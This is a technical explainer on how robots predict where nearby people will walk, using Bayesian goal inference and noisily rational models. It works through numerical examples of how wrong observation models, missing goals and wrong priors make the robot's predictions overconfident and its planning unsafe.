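# Wrong observation models and wrong priors in robots' predictions of people, and what they do to safety

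## How a robot predicts a person's movement and plans around it

Human motion prediction estimates where people near a robot will be over the next few seconds. A drone in a warehouse or a self-driving car at a junction needs these estimates because a path that is clear now may cross a person's path two seconds later. The robot gets them from a human model, a mathematical description of how a person moves and chooses actions. People differ, so many human models leave one quantity unknown, such as where the person is walking to, and the robot estimates it by watching the person. If the model describes behaviour wrongly, or the robot starts with a wrong guess about the unknown quantity, it predicts the wrong positions and may plan a path through the spot where the person is about to step.

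Bajcsy's 2022 Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorts human models into four families. Robust models include every position a person could reach. Physics-based models extrapolate the person's current motion, for instance at constant velocity. Pattern-based models are neural networks or other statistical models fitted to recordings of people. Planning-based models treat the person as pursuing an objective, such as reaching a door by a short route. The components of planning-based models are the easiest to inspect, so it is easiest to see how a prediction goes wrong in this family, though Bajcsy notes that many of the difficulties with wrong models also apply to the others.

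### A person, two goals and a heading

One example will serve throughout. It comes from Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*. A small wheeled robot has to cross a room in which one person is walking. The robot describes the person by a state x, here the position on the floor (h₁, h₂), and by an action u, here the heading, meaning the direction in which the person walks. The dynamics link the two:

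dh₁/dt = v cos u,  dh₂/dt = v sin u

The walking speed v is fixed, at about 0.6 metres per second (a slow walk) in Bajcsy's version of the example. These equations describe how the person's heading changes their position, but not which heading they will choose.

The observation model, P(u | x; λ), gives the probability of seeing action u in state x if the parameter is λ. In the example, λ is the person's goal, either g₁ or g₂. For each goal, the heading follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution whose mean points from the person's current position to that goal, with a standard deviation σ of 45 degrees. This is a loose model, in which the person walks more than 45 degrees off the direct line about a third of the time. In other applications λ might be how aggressively someone drives, or which visual cues a pedestrian attends to. Designers choose the parameter by hand or learn it from earlier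 data.

Suppose g₁ is 4 metres ahead of the person and 4 metres to the left, and g₂ is 4 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right. The direct lines to the goals are then 45 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead.

### Updating the belief

Before it has watched this particular person, the robot assigns a probability to each value of λ. That assignment is the prior. From then on its current probabilities, written b(λ), make up its belief, and every observed action changes them by Bayes' rule:

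b_new(λ) = P(u | x; λ) b(λ) / Σ P(u | x; λ′) b(λ′)

The sum runs over all the modelled values λ′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Start from an even prior, 0.5 for each goal, and let the person's first heading point straight at g₁. A Gaussian with this spread has a density of about 0.51 per radian at its own mean. The same heading lies 90 degrees, or two standard deviations, away from the direction of g₂, where the density has fallen to 0.51 × e⁻², about 0.07. The new belief in g₁ is 0.51 × 0.5 divided by (0.51 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 0.5), which comes to 0.88. A second observation of the same kind takes it above 0.98. Other first headings give other results:

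| First heading observed | Density if the goal is g₁ | Density if the goal is g₂ | Belief in g₁ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° left | 0.308 | 0.006 | 0.98 |
| 45° left (straight at g₁) | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.88 |
| 20° left | 0.435 | 0.179 | 0.71 |
| straight ahead | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.50 |
| 45° right (straight at g₂) | 0.069 | 0.508 | 0.12 |

A heading of 90 degrees to the left leads to neither goal, but it raises the belief in g₁ more than walking straight at g₁ does, because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the two densities. A heading that is unlikely under both goals can still strongly favor one of them if it is much less likely under the other. Walking straight ahead leaves the belief unchanged. The prior also matters. From a prior of 0.1 on g₁, the first step towards g₁ would raise the belief only to 0.45.

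Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) apply the same method to drivers in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*. A robot car plans to turn left at a junction while a human driver approaches in the opposite lane. Here λ is the driver's manoeuvre, either going straight on or turning left, and the action is the rate at which the driver's car turns. The paper counts the manoeuvre as learned once the belief in it reaches 0.9.

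### The noisily rational model

A Gaussian around the direct line is one way to write an observation model. A more general way begins with a score Q(x, u; λ) for each action, which measures how well action u in state x serves a person with goal λ. The noisily rational model then makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its score:

P(u | x; λ) = exp(βQ(x, u; λ)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′; λ))

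or, in short, P(u | x) ∝ exp(βQ(x, u)). Bajcsy traces the idea to econometrics and mathematical psychology, and describes the formula as a special case of Luce's choice rule, a psychological law of how people pick among options. Its appeal for robotics is that it does not require people to be perfect optimisers. They mostly do what serves the goal, and large departures are rarer than small ones.

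Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this model in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* for a small quadcopter that flies through a room with a walking person. The score of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance left to the goal afterwards. If the person is 4 metres from the goal, a one-metre step straight towards it scores −1 − 3 = −4. A one-metre step at right angles to that direction leaves 4.12 metres to go and scores −5.12.

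The number β sets how strongly this gap affects the probability of each action. At β = 0, all actions are equally likely and the goal does not affect the movement. The direct step is only 6 per cent more likely than the sideways one at β = 0.05, about three times as likely at β = 1, and about 75,000 times as likely at β = 10. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best action approaches 1. These ratios also depend on the step length, because a shorter step makes the gap in score smaller. For a step of 10 centimetres, β = 10 makes the direct step less than three times as likely as the sideways one, so a value of β means little without the units of Q and the time step.

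Fisac and colleagues call β the model confidence, the degree to which the robot should expect the person to follow the assumed goal. Much of the literature calls it the rationality coefficient, which suggests that a low value describes an erratic person, but a low value can also reflect a flaw in the model. Someone who walks around a puddle that the robot cannot detect has a good reason for the detour, but the robot's score leaves out the puddle. The Gaussian in the two-goal example fits the same formula if Q is minus half the squared angle between the heading and the goal direction, in radians. β is then 1/σ², or about 1.6 for a spread of 45 degrees, so a designer who chooses σ also sets β.

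### From the belief to a path

The planner needs positions, and the robot obtains them by running the human model forward in small time steps. For a given goal, the probability that the person goes from position x_k to position x_k+1 is a sum over headings:

P(x_k+1 | x_k; λ) = Σ P(x_k+1 | x_k, u) P(u | x_k; λ)

The first factor comes from the dynamics and is one if heading u leads to x_k+1 and zero otherwise. The second is the observation model. The robot repeats this step from every position reachable in the previous step, until it reaches the end of its prediction horizon. It does this for each goal, weights the results by its belief in that goal, and adds them up. This assumes that the person keeps one goal throughout. If the goal may change at any moment, the robot has to sum over every possible sequence of goals, and with two goals the number of sequences doubles at each step. Bajcsy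 found the computation prohibitive for horizons beyond 1.8 seconds.

Bajcsy's comparisons cover two seconds in 18 steps, during which the person in the example walks 1.2 metres. If the goal is g₁, the headings scatter around the line to g₁. Some of the walking therefore goes sideways, and the average advance along the line is about 0.88 metres. The model draws a new deviation at every step, and those to the left and right largely cancel, so the sideways spread after two seconds has a standard deviation of only about 17 centimetres. The full prediction consists of two compact clouds, one on the way to each goal, separated by a strip of floor more than half a metre wide where the model puts very little probability. These widths depend partly on the number of steps. With four half-second steps instead of 18 shorter ones, fewer deviations would cancel and the sideways spread would roughly double.

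A probability for every spot on the floor is more than most planners can use. The robot therefore cuts the distribution down to a predicted set, the future positions likely enough to avoid:

K_ε(τ) = { x : P(x at time t + τ | x now) > ε }

The state threshold ε is a design parameter. Raising it shrinks the set and gives the robot more room, but the robot then ignores more of the places where the person might be. Fisac and colleagues instead apply their threshold to the probability of collision. Their planner adds up the probability of all the positions in which the person would be in contact with the quadcopter, and rejects any point of a candidate path where the total exceeds 1 per cent.

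The planner treats the predicted set as an obstacle that moves and changes shape. At time τ along its path the robot must be outside K_ε(τ), though it may cross ground that the person will have left by then. It must also avoid the walls and furniture on its map and make progress towards its goal. Bansal and colleagues use receding-horizon planning, in which the robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, observes the person again, updates its belief and replans. Bajcsy reports experiments with two quadcopters and two people in which the robots predicted two seconds ahead and replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds.

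This scheme keeps prediction and planning separate, mainly because solving them together takes too much computation. Fisac and colleagues assume outright that the person does not react to the robot. The robot must therefore avoid collisions without relying on the person to make way, although the person may do so.

### The full reachable set

A robot can also predict a person's movement without modeling their intentions. It can compute the full reachable set, which contains every position the person could physically reach in a given time. A position x belongs to the set for time τ if some sequence of actions u(·) takes the person from their present position to x in time τ. Computing this set requires the person's dynamics and a limit on their speed, but not an observation model, a prior or a belief.

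For a walker at 0.6 metres per second who can turn at will, the full reachable set after two seconds is a disc with a radius of 1.2 metres and an area of about 4.5 square metres. Ellipses that hold 95 per cent of each of the two clouds above cover about 0.6 square metres in total, roughly an eighth of the disc. By trusting the human model, the robot gains the rest of the disc as space it can plan through. With ε = 0, the predicted set includes every position with nonzero probability. In this example it grows into the full reachable set, because a Gaussian gives every heading some density.

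The disc is safe as long as the person stays within the speed limit, but it quickly fills a room. Fisac and colleagues flew their quadcopter in a space 3.66 metres square, where a person walking at one metre per second from the middle can reach any wall in under two seconds. In Bajcsy's version of the two-goal scene, a robot that plans around the full reachable set has to leave the environment.

### Sensor noise, a wrong observation model and a wrong prior

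In this field, an observation model describes the person's behaviour. Elsewhere in robotics, the term usually describes a sensor, and gives how likely a camera or laser scanner is to return a certain reading, given where things really are. The two are easy to confuse because the robot never measures a heading directly. It measures two successive positions and computes which action leads from one to the other. If it measures every tenth of a second, a person moving at 0.6 metres per second covers 6 centimetres between measurements, and a sideways error of 3 centimetres in one of them turns the computed heading by 27 degrees. This error is sensor noise in the evidence, and better sensors or averaging over time will reduce it.

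With a wrong observation model, the robot measures the person's heading correctly but assigns the wrong probabilities to it, perhaps because people in this room wander more than a spread of 45 degrees allows. In the worst case the model is misspecified, which means that no value of the parameter describes how the person behaves. This happens in the two-goal room when someone walks to a window midway between g₁ and g₂. The robot considers only g₁ and g₂ as possible goals, so it can't infer that the person is going to the window, however long it watches.

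A robot with a wrong prior considers the true value possible but initially gives it too little probability. Bansal and colleagues define a wrong prior as one whose most probable value is not the true one. If the observation model is sound, further observations will tend to correct the error, and the main concern is how long that takes.

The founding papers set sensor noise aside. Bansal and colleagues assume that the robot and the person are sensed accurately at all times. In their hardware tests, a motion-capture system, which follows a person with fixed cameras, supplied the person's position 200 times a second. Fisac and colleagues used a similar system at about 235 measurements a second, and note that a more realistic setting would need something like laser scanning. Robots outside the laboratory will also have sensor errors, but in these studies any bad prediction must come from the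 model of the person's behaviour.

In 2019, Bansal, Bajcsy, Ellis Ratner, Anca Dragan and Claire Tomlin wrote that predictors of this kind can predict poorly "when the prior is incorrect or the observation model is misspecified", which is likely to make the robot behave unsafely. They say the predicted set depends heavily on the prior, so an inaccurate prior can make the set too optimistic. The problem gets worse when the person's true goal is not among the modelled ones. The positions the person is about to occupy may then have predicted probabilities below ε, and the planner treats those positions as free space.

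## What a wrong observation model does to the prediction

Because Bayes' rule uses only the ratios between densities, the robot never checks whether any modelled value of the parameter describes the person well. Log-odds make the consequences easy to follow. The log-odds of g₁ against g₂ are the natural logarithm of b(g₁)/b(g₂), which is 0 for an even belief, 2.2 for a belief of 0.90 in g₁ and 4.6 for 0.99. Dividing Bayes' rule for g₁ by Bayes' rule for g₂ cancels the sum in the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

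log-odds after n observations = log-odds of the prior + Σ log [ P(u_k | x_k; g₁) / P(u_k | x_k; g₂) ]

Each observation therefore adds one term to the log-odds for as long as the robot watches. If the goals in the two-goal room are so far away that their directions stay at 45 degrees to the left and right, a heading of u degrees to the left of straight ahead adds 90u/σ² to the log-odds of g₁, with σ also in degrees. At σ = 45, a heading straight at g₁ adds 2.

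### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the person is walking to a window 5 degrees to the left of the middle, and the robot knows only of g₁ and g₂. (The numbers here are calculated from the formula, not taken from an experiment.) Each observed heading adds 0.22 to the log-odds of g₁, so an even belief reaches 0.90 after ten observations and 0.99 after 20. At ten observations a second, the robot takes two seconds to become almost certain that the person is going to g₁, when they are actually going to the window. In that time, the person walks 1.2 metres and strays about 10 centimetres from the middle line.

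As the robot's belief shifts towards g₁, its prediction assigns less probability to positions on the way to g₂ and nearly all of it to positions around the line to g₁. Two seconds later the person will be about 77 centimetres to the side of that line, more than four standard deviations from the centre of the predicted distribution.

The quantity that decides between the goals is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a modelled distribution lies from the true one. If p₀(u) is the true density of the person's headings, the divergence of the model for λ is

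D(p₀ ‖ λ) = E[ log p₀(u) − log P(u | x; λ) ]

where the average E runs over the headings the person really takes. It is zero if the model is exactly right. On average, each observation adds D(p₀ ‖ g₂) − D(p₀ ‖ g₁) to the log-odds of g₁. If the headings of the person going to the window scatter by 10 degrees, the divergence is 1.42 for g₁ and 1.65 for g₂. Both models fit badly, but only the difference of 0.22 enters the belief. It would climb just as fast if the divergences were 0 and 0.22, with g₁ exactly right.

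When the robot's observation model is wrong, more data makes the robot surer of the least bad value on its list. Statisticians have long known the general result. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the belief ends up confined to a particular set of parameter values even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe how the belief shrinks to the value with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, if there is only one such value. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), gives a similar result for models too rich for a finite list of parameters.

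These theorems mostly assume repeated draws from one fixed distribution, but the direction to a nearby goal changes as a person walks. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the belief needs further assumptions to concentrate, and a preliminary extension to independent observations from changing distributions. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) drops the technical smoothness assumptions, for both right and wrong models, provided that the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior density are concave in the parameter, so they never curve upwards. A robot that estimates a goal direction on a continuous scale with the Gaussian model meets the condition on the likelihood. For a list of two goals, the theorem is not needed because the sum of log-odds already gives the result.

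### A person who walks exactly between the goals

If the window is exactly in the middle, the two goals are equally wrong. When a person walks perfectly straight, the log-odds don't change and the belief stays at 0.5. But real people sway, and Berk found that when several parameter values are equally close to the truth, the belief over them may not converge.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, investigated why Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees so often report near-certainty. In their simplest example, a fair coin is tossed and the analysis compares only two models, one in which the coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time and one in which it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. After 1,000 tosses, the probability of the first model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27 per cent of datasets. After a million tosses, it lies in that range in fewer than 1 per cent.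 In nearly every large dataset, the analysis assigns almost all the probability to one of the two wrong models, and which one it favours depends on chance.

The robot can also become confident in one goal by chance. If the person's headings scatter independently by 10 degrees around straight ahead, the log-odds follow a random walk with a typical step of 0.44. After 20 observations, there is a 27 per cent chance that the robot assigns more than 90 per cent probability to one of the two goals. After 100 observations, there is a 30 per cent chance that it assigns more than 99 per cent.

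The problem can persist for many observations even when one wrong model is slightly better than the other. Yang and Zhu replaced the 40 per cent coin with a 42 per cent one, which is closer to the truth and will receive almost all the probability given enough tosses. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still received a probability above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of datasets. In their words, the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable". *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar behaviour in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where one model receives almost all the probability although other measures of fit show no large difference.

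The forward prediction introduces a second error in this case, even if the belief stays at 0.5. For a single step, the model gives a heading straight ahead slightly more density than a heading straight at a goal, because both goals contribute to the middle. Over several steps, it gives an average heading of straight ahead less density than one straight at a goal. The average of ten independent headings has a standard deviation of only 45/√10, or about 14 degrees, so straight ahead is more than three standard deviations from the direction of either goal.

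| Steps predicted | Density of an average heading straight ahead, relative to one straight at a goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 107% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 18 | 0.02% |

Each step was plausible on its own, but the model assigns almost no probability to the whole path. Bansal and colleagues describe the same effect in their comparison of predictors, where a series of moderately likely actions leads to positions that a Bayesian prediction treats as very unlikely. In their test, as here, the person walked to an unmodelled goal midway between the modelled ones, and the robot that relied on the Bayesian prediction collided with the person. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals is still certain that the person is going to one of them.

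Closed lists of goals are still in use. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that helps a person steer a cursor. For each goal in a fixed set, the system scores the person's input by its angle from the best direction to that goal, applies a rationality parameter β and updates the goal's probability by Bayes' rule. After calibration on 1,968 trajectories with known goals, it picked the right goal in 74.6 per cent of 194 new trajectories when a quarter of the path was complete, and in 98.7 per cent at three quarters. These figures apply only to people heading for a listed goal, so they don't provide an estimate of the error for anyone else.

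A robot could instead generate candidate goals as it goes along. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) tests this in simulation, using language models to propose goals. An existing method that combines such proposals with Bayesian reasoning named the right goal first 57 per cent of the time and made 13.4 mistakes per interaction. Letting the robot ask about two questions per interaction raised accuracy to 75–79 per cent and cut mistakes to between three and four. Most of the gain therefore depends on the person answering questions, which a robot crossing a stranger's path has no time to ask.

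### The wrong spread, or the wrong β

In the observation model, the spread σ sets both how widely the predicted headings scatter and how much each observation counts as evidence. Because the log-odds term is 90u/σ², halving the assumed spread quadruples the evidence the robot draws from the same heading. In the noisily rational form of the model, where β = 1/σ², halving σ is the same as quadrupling β.

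| Assumed spread | Added to log-odds by a heading 5° left | Belief in g₁ after 5 observations | Belief in g₁ after 20 observations | Relative density straight ahead after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 57% |
| 45° | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.3% |
| 22.5° | 0.89 | 0.99 | above 0.9999999 | about 4 in a billion |

The second to fourth columns are for the person who walks 5 degrees to the left, and the last column is for the person who walks exactly between the goals. A designer who halves the spread to get tighter predictions makes the first error happen sooner and the second error worse. Too wide a spread has milder effects. The robot learns slowly, even when the person is walking straight to a listed goal, and it avoids floor space that the person will not use.

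Kleijn and van der Vaart give an exact example of how a wrong spread distorts the robot's stated certainty. The robot models its observations as normal with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is σ₀. After n observations, its 95 per cent interval for the mean has a half-width of 1.96/√n. To contain the mean 95 per cent of the time, the interval would need a half-width of 1.96σ₀/√n. If the true spread is twice the assumed one, the robot's interval contains the mean only 67 per cent of the time, and if it is five times as large, 30 per cent of the time. Watching longer does not change these percentages, because both half-widths shrink at the same rate. The estimate in this example is still centred correctly, since only the spread is wrong.

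### What the assumed reward leaves out

The score that Fisac and colleagues use counts only distance, so anything else the person cares about shows up as a deviation. For example, suppose a person is walking to g₁ and the robot's belief in g₁ is 0.88. The person sees a wet patch that the robot cannot detect and walks around it, heading 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead for one second. Each of the ten observations in that second subtracts 0.89 from the log-odds, which lowers the robot's belief in g₁ to 0.001. Once the person turns back towards g₁, five more observations bring the belief back above 0.90. The belief recovers because the true goal was on the list, but for about a second the robot predicts movement in the wrong direction.

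If the robot considers only one goal, its belief in that goal stays at 1 because it has no other goal to shift belief to. Its predictions therefore stay on the direct line to the goal throughout the detour, as in the case Fisac and colleagues study, where a person with a known goal walks around a coffee spill.

When only the person can see an obstacle, the robot is also mistaken about the options open to them. It interprets their detour as a refusal of the direct path, which was not available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that assuming the wrong set of options can in some cases be catastrophic for what a robot infers about a person's aims.

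One response is to allow several ways of reaching each goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that stores a bank of policies for every goal, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot updates its belief using the equally weighted average of the observed action's probability under each goal's policies. Suppose the bank for g₁ contains a direct route and a detour. A step along the detour then keeps at least half the probability it has under the detour policy, so g₁ loses at most log 2, about 0.69, in log-odds per step compared with using the detour policy alone for that goal. This limits the loss per step only for detours included in the bank. The loss still accumulates, because the robot takes a new average at every step without keeping track of which route fitted the earlier steps.

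### Counting one decision many times

Summing log-odds treats every action as an independent choice, but people usually pick a direction and hold it for a while. If someone decides to bear 5 degrees to the left and keeps to it for a second, a robot that observes ten times a second counts that one decision as ten pieces of evidence. At 50 observations a second, with the same σ, it would reach a belief of 0.90 in a fifth of a second, after the person had walked 12 centimetres and moved one centimetre sideways. To draw the same evidence per second as it did at ten observations a second, it would need a σ of about 100 degrees. A value of σ or β that works at one observation rate can therefore make the robot badly overconfident at another.

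The assumption that headings are independent also affects the forward prediction. The predicted clouds are narrow because deviations are expected to cancel, so a person who keeps deviating in the same direction walks out of the side of the cloud. Such persistent deviations also make the belief drift randomly between two wrong goals faster than the calculation with independent headings suggests.

Two partial corrections slow the growth of false certainty, though neither adds the window to the list of goals. When Fisac and colleagues update a belief about β, they move it slightly towards a uniform distribution between observations, so that older observations count for less. The same step could apply to a belief about goals. If the robot mixed in 5 per cent of an even belief before each update, its belief in g₁ would level off at about 0.91 for the person heading 5 degrees to the left. Grünwald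 and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, propose putting an exponent, which they call the learning rate, on the likelihood in Bayes' rule. They developed it for regression problems in which the belief moved to ever more complicated models as the data grew. In the two-goal room, an exponent of one quarter would cut the evidence from each observation to a quarter while leaving the predicted scatter of headings unchanged.

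### A person who reacts to the robot

Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot. This assumption is cautious for planning once the robot has a prediction, but not for forming the belief that the prediction comes from.

Suppose a robot approaches from the right and the person, who is walking straight ahead, gives way by bearing 10 degrees to the left. Each observation adds 0.44 to the log-odds of g₁, and after half a second the robot's belief in g₁ has risen from 0.5 to 0.90. The person turned because the robot approached, but the robot attributes the turn to the person's goal. It predicts that the person will keep moving left, which makes the space ahead of them look free. If the robot moves into that space, the person may have to bear further left, and the belief in g₁ rises again. Once the robot has passed or stopped, the person has no more reason to go left,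 and the prediction fails when they return to their course.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals* deliberately uses such reactions. Its robot looks for states where the policies for different goals differ most in the next action, since an observation there best distinguishes the goals, and it tries to influence people to reveal their goals. This replaces the assumption that people do not react with a model of how they react, and that model can also be wrong.

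### When small model errors cause large errors in the inferred reward

These errors would matter less if a nearly correct observation model always led to a nearly correct estimate. Researchers have studied whether it does mainly for reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning. There, the robot uses recorded behaviour to estimate λ, the set of numbers in a reward function that describes how much the person values each outcome. The goal a person is walking towards is a simple case of λ.

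*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The robot in the paper picks the parameter value that makes the observed actions most probable under its assumed model of the person. The model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and the inference error is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

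The discouraging theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model, any dataset and any limit on the model's error, however small, some true behaviour within that limit makes the squared inference error more than half the largest possible. The model's error stays within the limit in every state and for every parameter value, and the observed actions are the most probable ones under the true behaviour. The proof starts from the assumed model and, for the true parameter value only, raises the probability of an interval around each action in the dataset, so narrow that the divergence hardly changes. But the data consist of exactly those actions, and the robot cannot tell that they indicate this parameter value. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice because the behaviour has to be built around the dataset, and actions almost identical to the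 observed ones must remain much less probable.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition on the true and the assumed behaviour. The logarithm of the probability of each action must curve downwards in the parameter by at least a fixed amount c > 0, a property called strong log-concavity. Then

E[ ‖λ_inferred − λ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) E[ D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour) ]

The average on the left is over datasets, while the one on the right is over the states the person visits, at the true parameter value, so errors in situations that never occur do not count. In the heading model, for example, let the parameter be the direction of the goal on a continuous scale, so that c = 1/σ², and suppose the person always walks m degrees to one side of the direct line. The divergence is then m²/(2σ²), the bound is m², and the robot's estimate is indeed wrong by exactly m degrees.

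In the two-goal room, a person 5 degrees from the middle made the robot nearly certain of a goal 40 degrees away. The theorem does not exclude this, because it covers a continuous parameter whose true value is among those considered, not an incomplete list. Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary navigation. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is the best action if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the same action supports two separate ranges of values.

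They also bound the divergence for two human biases, wrong beliefs about how actions work and too much weight on immediate rewards. Both bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but the constants are large. With the values from their grid experiments (five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), the first bound is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs. This guarantees almost nothing for any realistic error, so the practical evidence has to come from the experiments.

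In those experiments, simulated agents crossed small grids with lava and a 30 per cent chance of slipping, or landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. Some underestimated the chance of slipping, some were short-sighted, some misjudged the engines and some were still learning. In each setting, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. The team then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players and used it as the true behaviour. The reward error fell as they moved the robot's assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. However, the test covered only one game and one pooled imitation of ten players, and every improved model was a mixture that already included the policy used as the true behaviour. The result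 supports the claim that better human models help, but doesn't show that a typical model is good enough.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied larger errors. They compared a robot that knew what kind of irrationality a simulated person had with one that always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. The wrong assumption damaged the inference far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead goes to a poor reward nearby because a better one is more than four steps away. The robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. This is compatible with the findings of Hong and colleagues, since ignoring a whole type of bias is not a small error.

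Skalse and Abate study how much error the standard models tolerate, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for when a difference between real and assumed behaviour leads to faulty conclusions about the reward. They regard a model free of all misspecification as out of reach, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Learning the observation model and the person's aims together from the same behaviour does not easily solve this problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a learner which prefers simple joint explanations will always have degenerate solutions available. In the two-goal room, a person who walks accurately to the window and a person who walks to g₁ with a steady bias of 40 degrees follow the same track across the floor, so the robot cannot distinguish them by watching the track.

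## What a wrong prior does, and how long the error lasts

A wrong prior enters the calculation only once, whereas a wrong observation model distorts every update. The prior sets the starting value of the log-odds sum, which gives one goal a head start. If the observation model is right, the model for the true goal has a divergence of zero. Each observation then moves the sum toward the true goal, on average, by the whole divergence between the two modelled distributions, as Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić show in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (2015). In the two-goal room, with the goals far away and headings that scatter by the modelled 45 degrees, the average shift is 2 per observation, so enough observations will outweigh any finite head start.

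But if a goal's prior is zero, no amount of watching will raise the robot's belief in it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a number that depends on the new evidence, and zero times any number is zero. The robot then behaves as if the goal were missing from its list, as the window was in the earlier example.

Rounding can also produce zeros. With two goals, a robot can store only b(g₁) and compute b(g₂) as 1 − b(g₁). If it starts from an even prior and observes the person heading straight at g₁ about 19 times in a row, b(g₁) rounds to exactly 1 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. At ten observations a second, this takes less than two seconds. From then on, b(g₂) is zero and the robot cannot learn that the person has turned towards g₂. Storing the log-odds instead avoids the problem.

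### A prior of 0.99 on the wrong goal

Suppose the prior gives 0.99 to g₁ and 0.01 to g₂, and the person goes to g₂. The numbers for the two-goal room are again calculated, not measured. The log-odds of g₂ start at ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.6. A belief of 0.90 corresponds to +2.2, so the observations have to add 6.8. If the person walks straight at g₂, each observation adds 2, and the belief in g₂ rises to 0.07, 0.36, 0.80 and then 0.97, passing 0.90 at the fourth observation. If the person leans only 15 degrees towards g₂, perhaps because furniture blocks the direct line, each observation adds 0.67, and the robot needs 11 observations to pass 0.90.

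| Prior on g₂ | Observations to reach 0.90, walking straight at g₂ | Leaning 15° towards g₂ | Leaning 5° towards g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 0.000001 | 9 | 25 | 73 |

The prior affects the result only through its logarithm, so the robot needs a modest number of observations to overcome even a very bad prior if the person's movement is clear, and more if the movement is ambiguous. These counts assume a steady heading. If the person aims at g₂ but their heading varies with the modelled scatter of 45 degrees, four observations are enough in only about 62 per cent of cases, and eight in about 95 per cent.

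At ten observations a second, the four observations take 0.4 seconds and the person walks 24 centimetres. The 11 observations take 1.1 seconds and 66 centimetres. The danger during that interval depends partly on the planner. Under the 1 per cent collision limit that Fisac and colleagues use, the routes to g₂ cannot push any point over the limit by themselves at the start, because together they hold only 1 per cent of the probability. The robot may therefore plan across the route the person is about to take. One observed heading straight at g₂ raises the belief in g₂ to 7 per cent, which can be enough to make the planner avoid the middle of that route. With a prior of one in a million, the belief is still below 1 per cent after four such headings. If the person leans 15 degrees, it is still below 1 per cent after 13 observations, when the person has walked 78 centimetres.

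A prior that is accurate for a population can still be wrong for an individual. *Real-Time Predictive Modeling and Robust Avoidance of Pedestrians with Uncertain, Changing Intentions* (Ferguson, Luders and colleagues, 2014) sets the initial probability of each motion pattern in proportion to the number of recorded trajectories that followed it. If 99 of 100 recorded people walked to g₁, this method gives the prior of 0.99. In the sense that Bansal and colleagues use, that prior is wrong for the one person in a hundred who walks elsewhere, and a robot in a busy building will meet such a person every day.

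Other systems start from a uniform prior. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) uses one for six objects that an operator may want a remote arm to pick up. Each object starts with a probability of about 0.17, so no wrong goal starts ahead of the true one. However, the robot recognises common goals more slowly than it would with a prior based on past behaviour, which would correctly give them a higher starting probability.

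### The learner as a dynamical system

The table covers people who hold one heading. To find the fastest and slowest learning over all the ways a person might walk, Bansal and colleagues treat the robot's belief as part of a dynamical system. They join the person's position x and the belief b in one joint state, z = (x, b). In the two-goal room this consists of three numbers, the two floor coordinates and the belief in g₁. Each heading u changes both parts, because it moves the person and also gives the robot new evidence. The belief follows

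db/dt = γ(b₊ − b) + k(b)

where b₊ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after observing u. The number γ acts as the observation rate. If it is very large, the belief jumps to b₊ at once, and if it is zero, observations have no effect. The drift term k(b) describes changes in the person's own goal over time. Bansal and colleagues set it to zero in their two-goal example.

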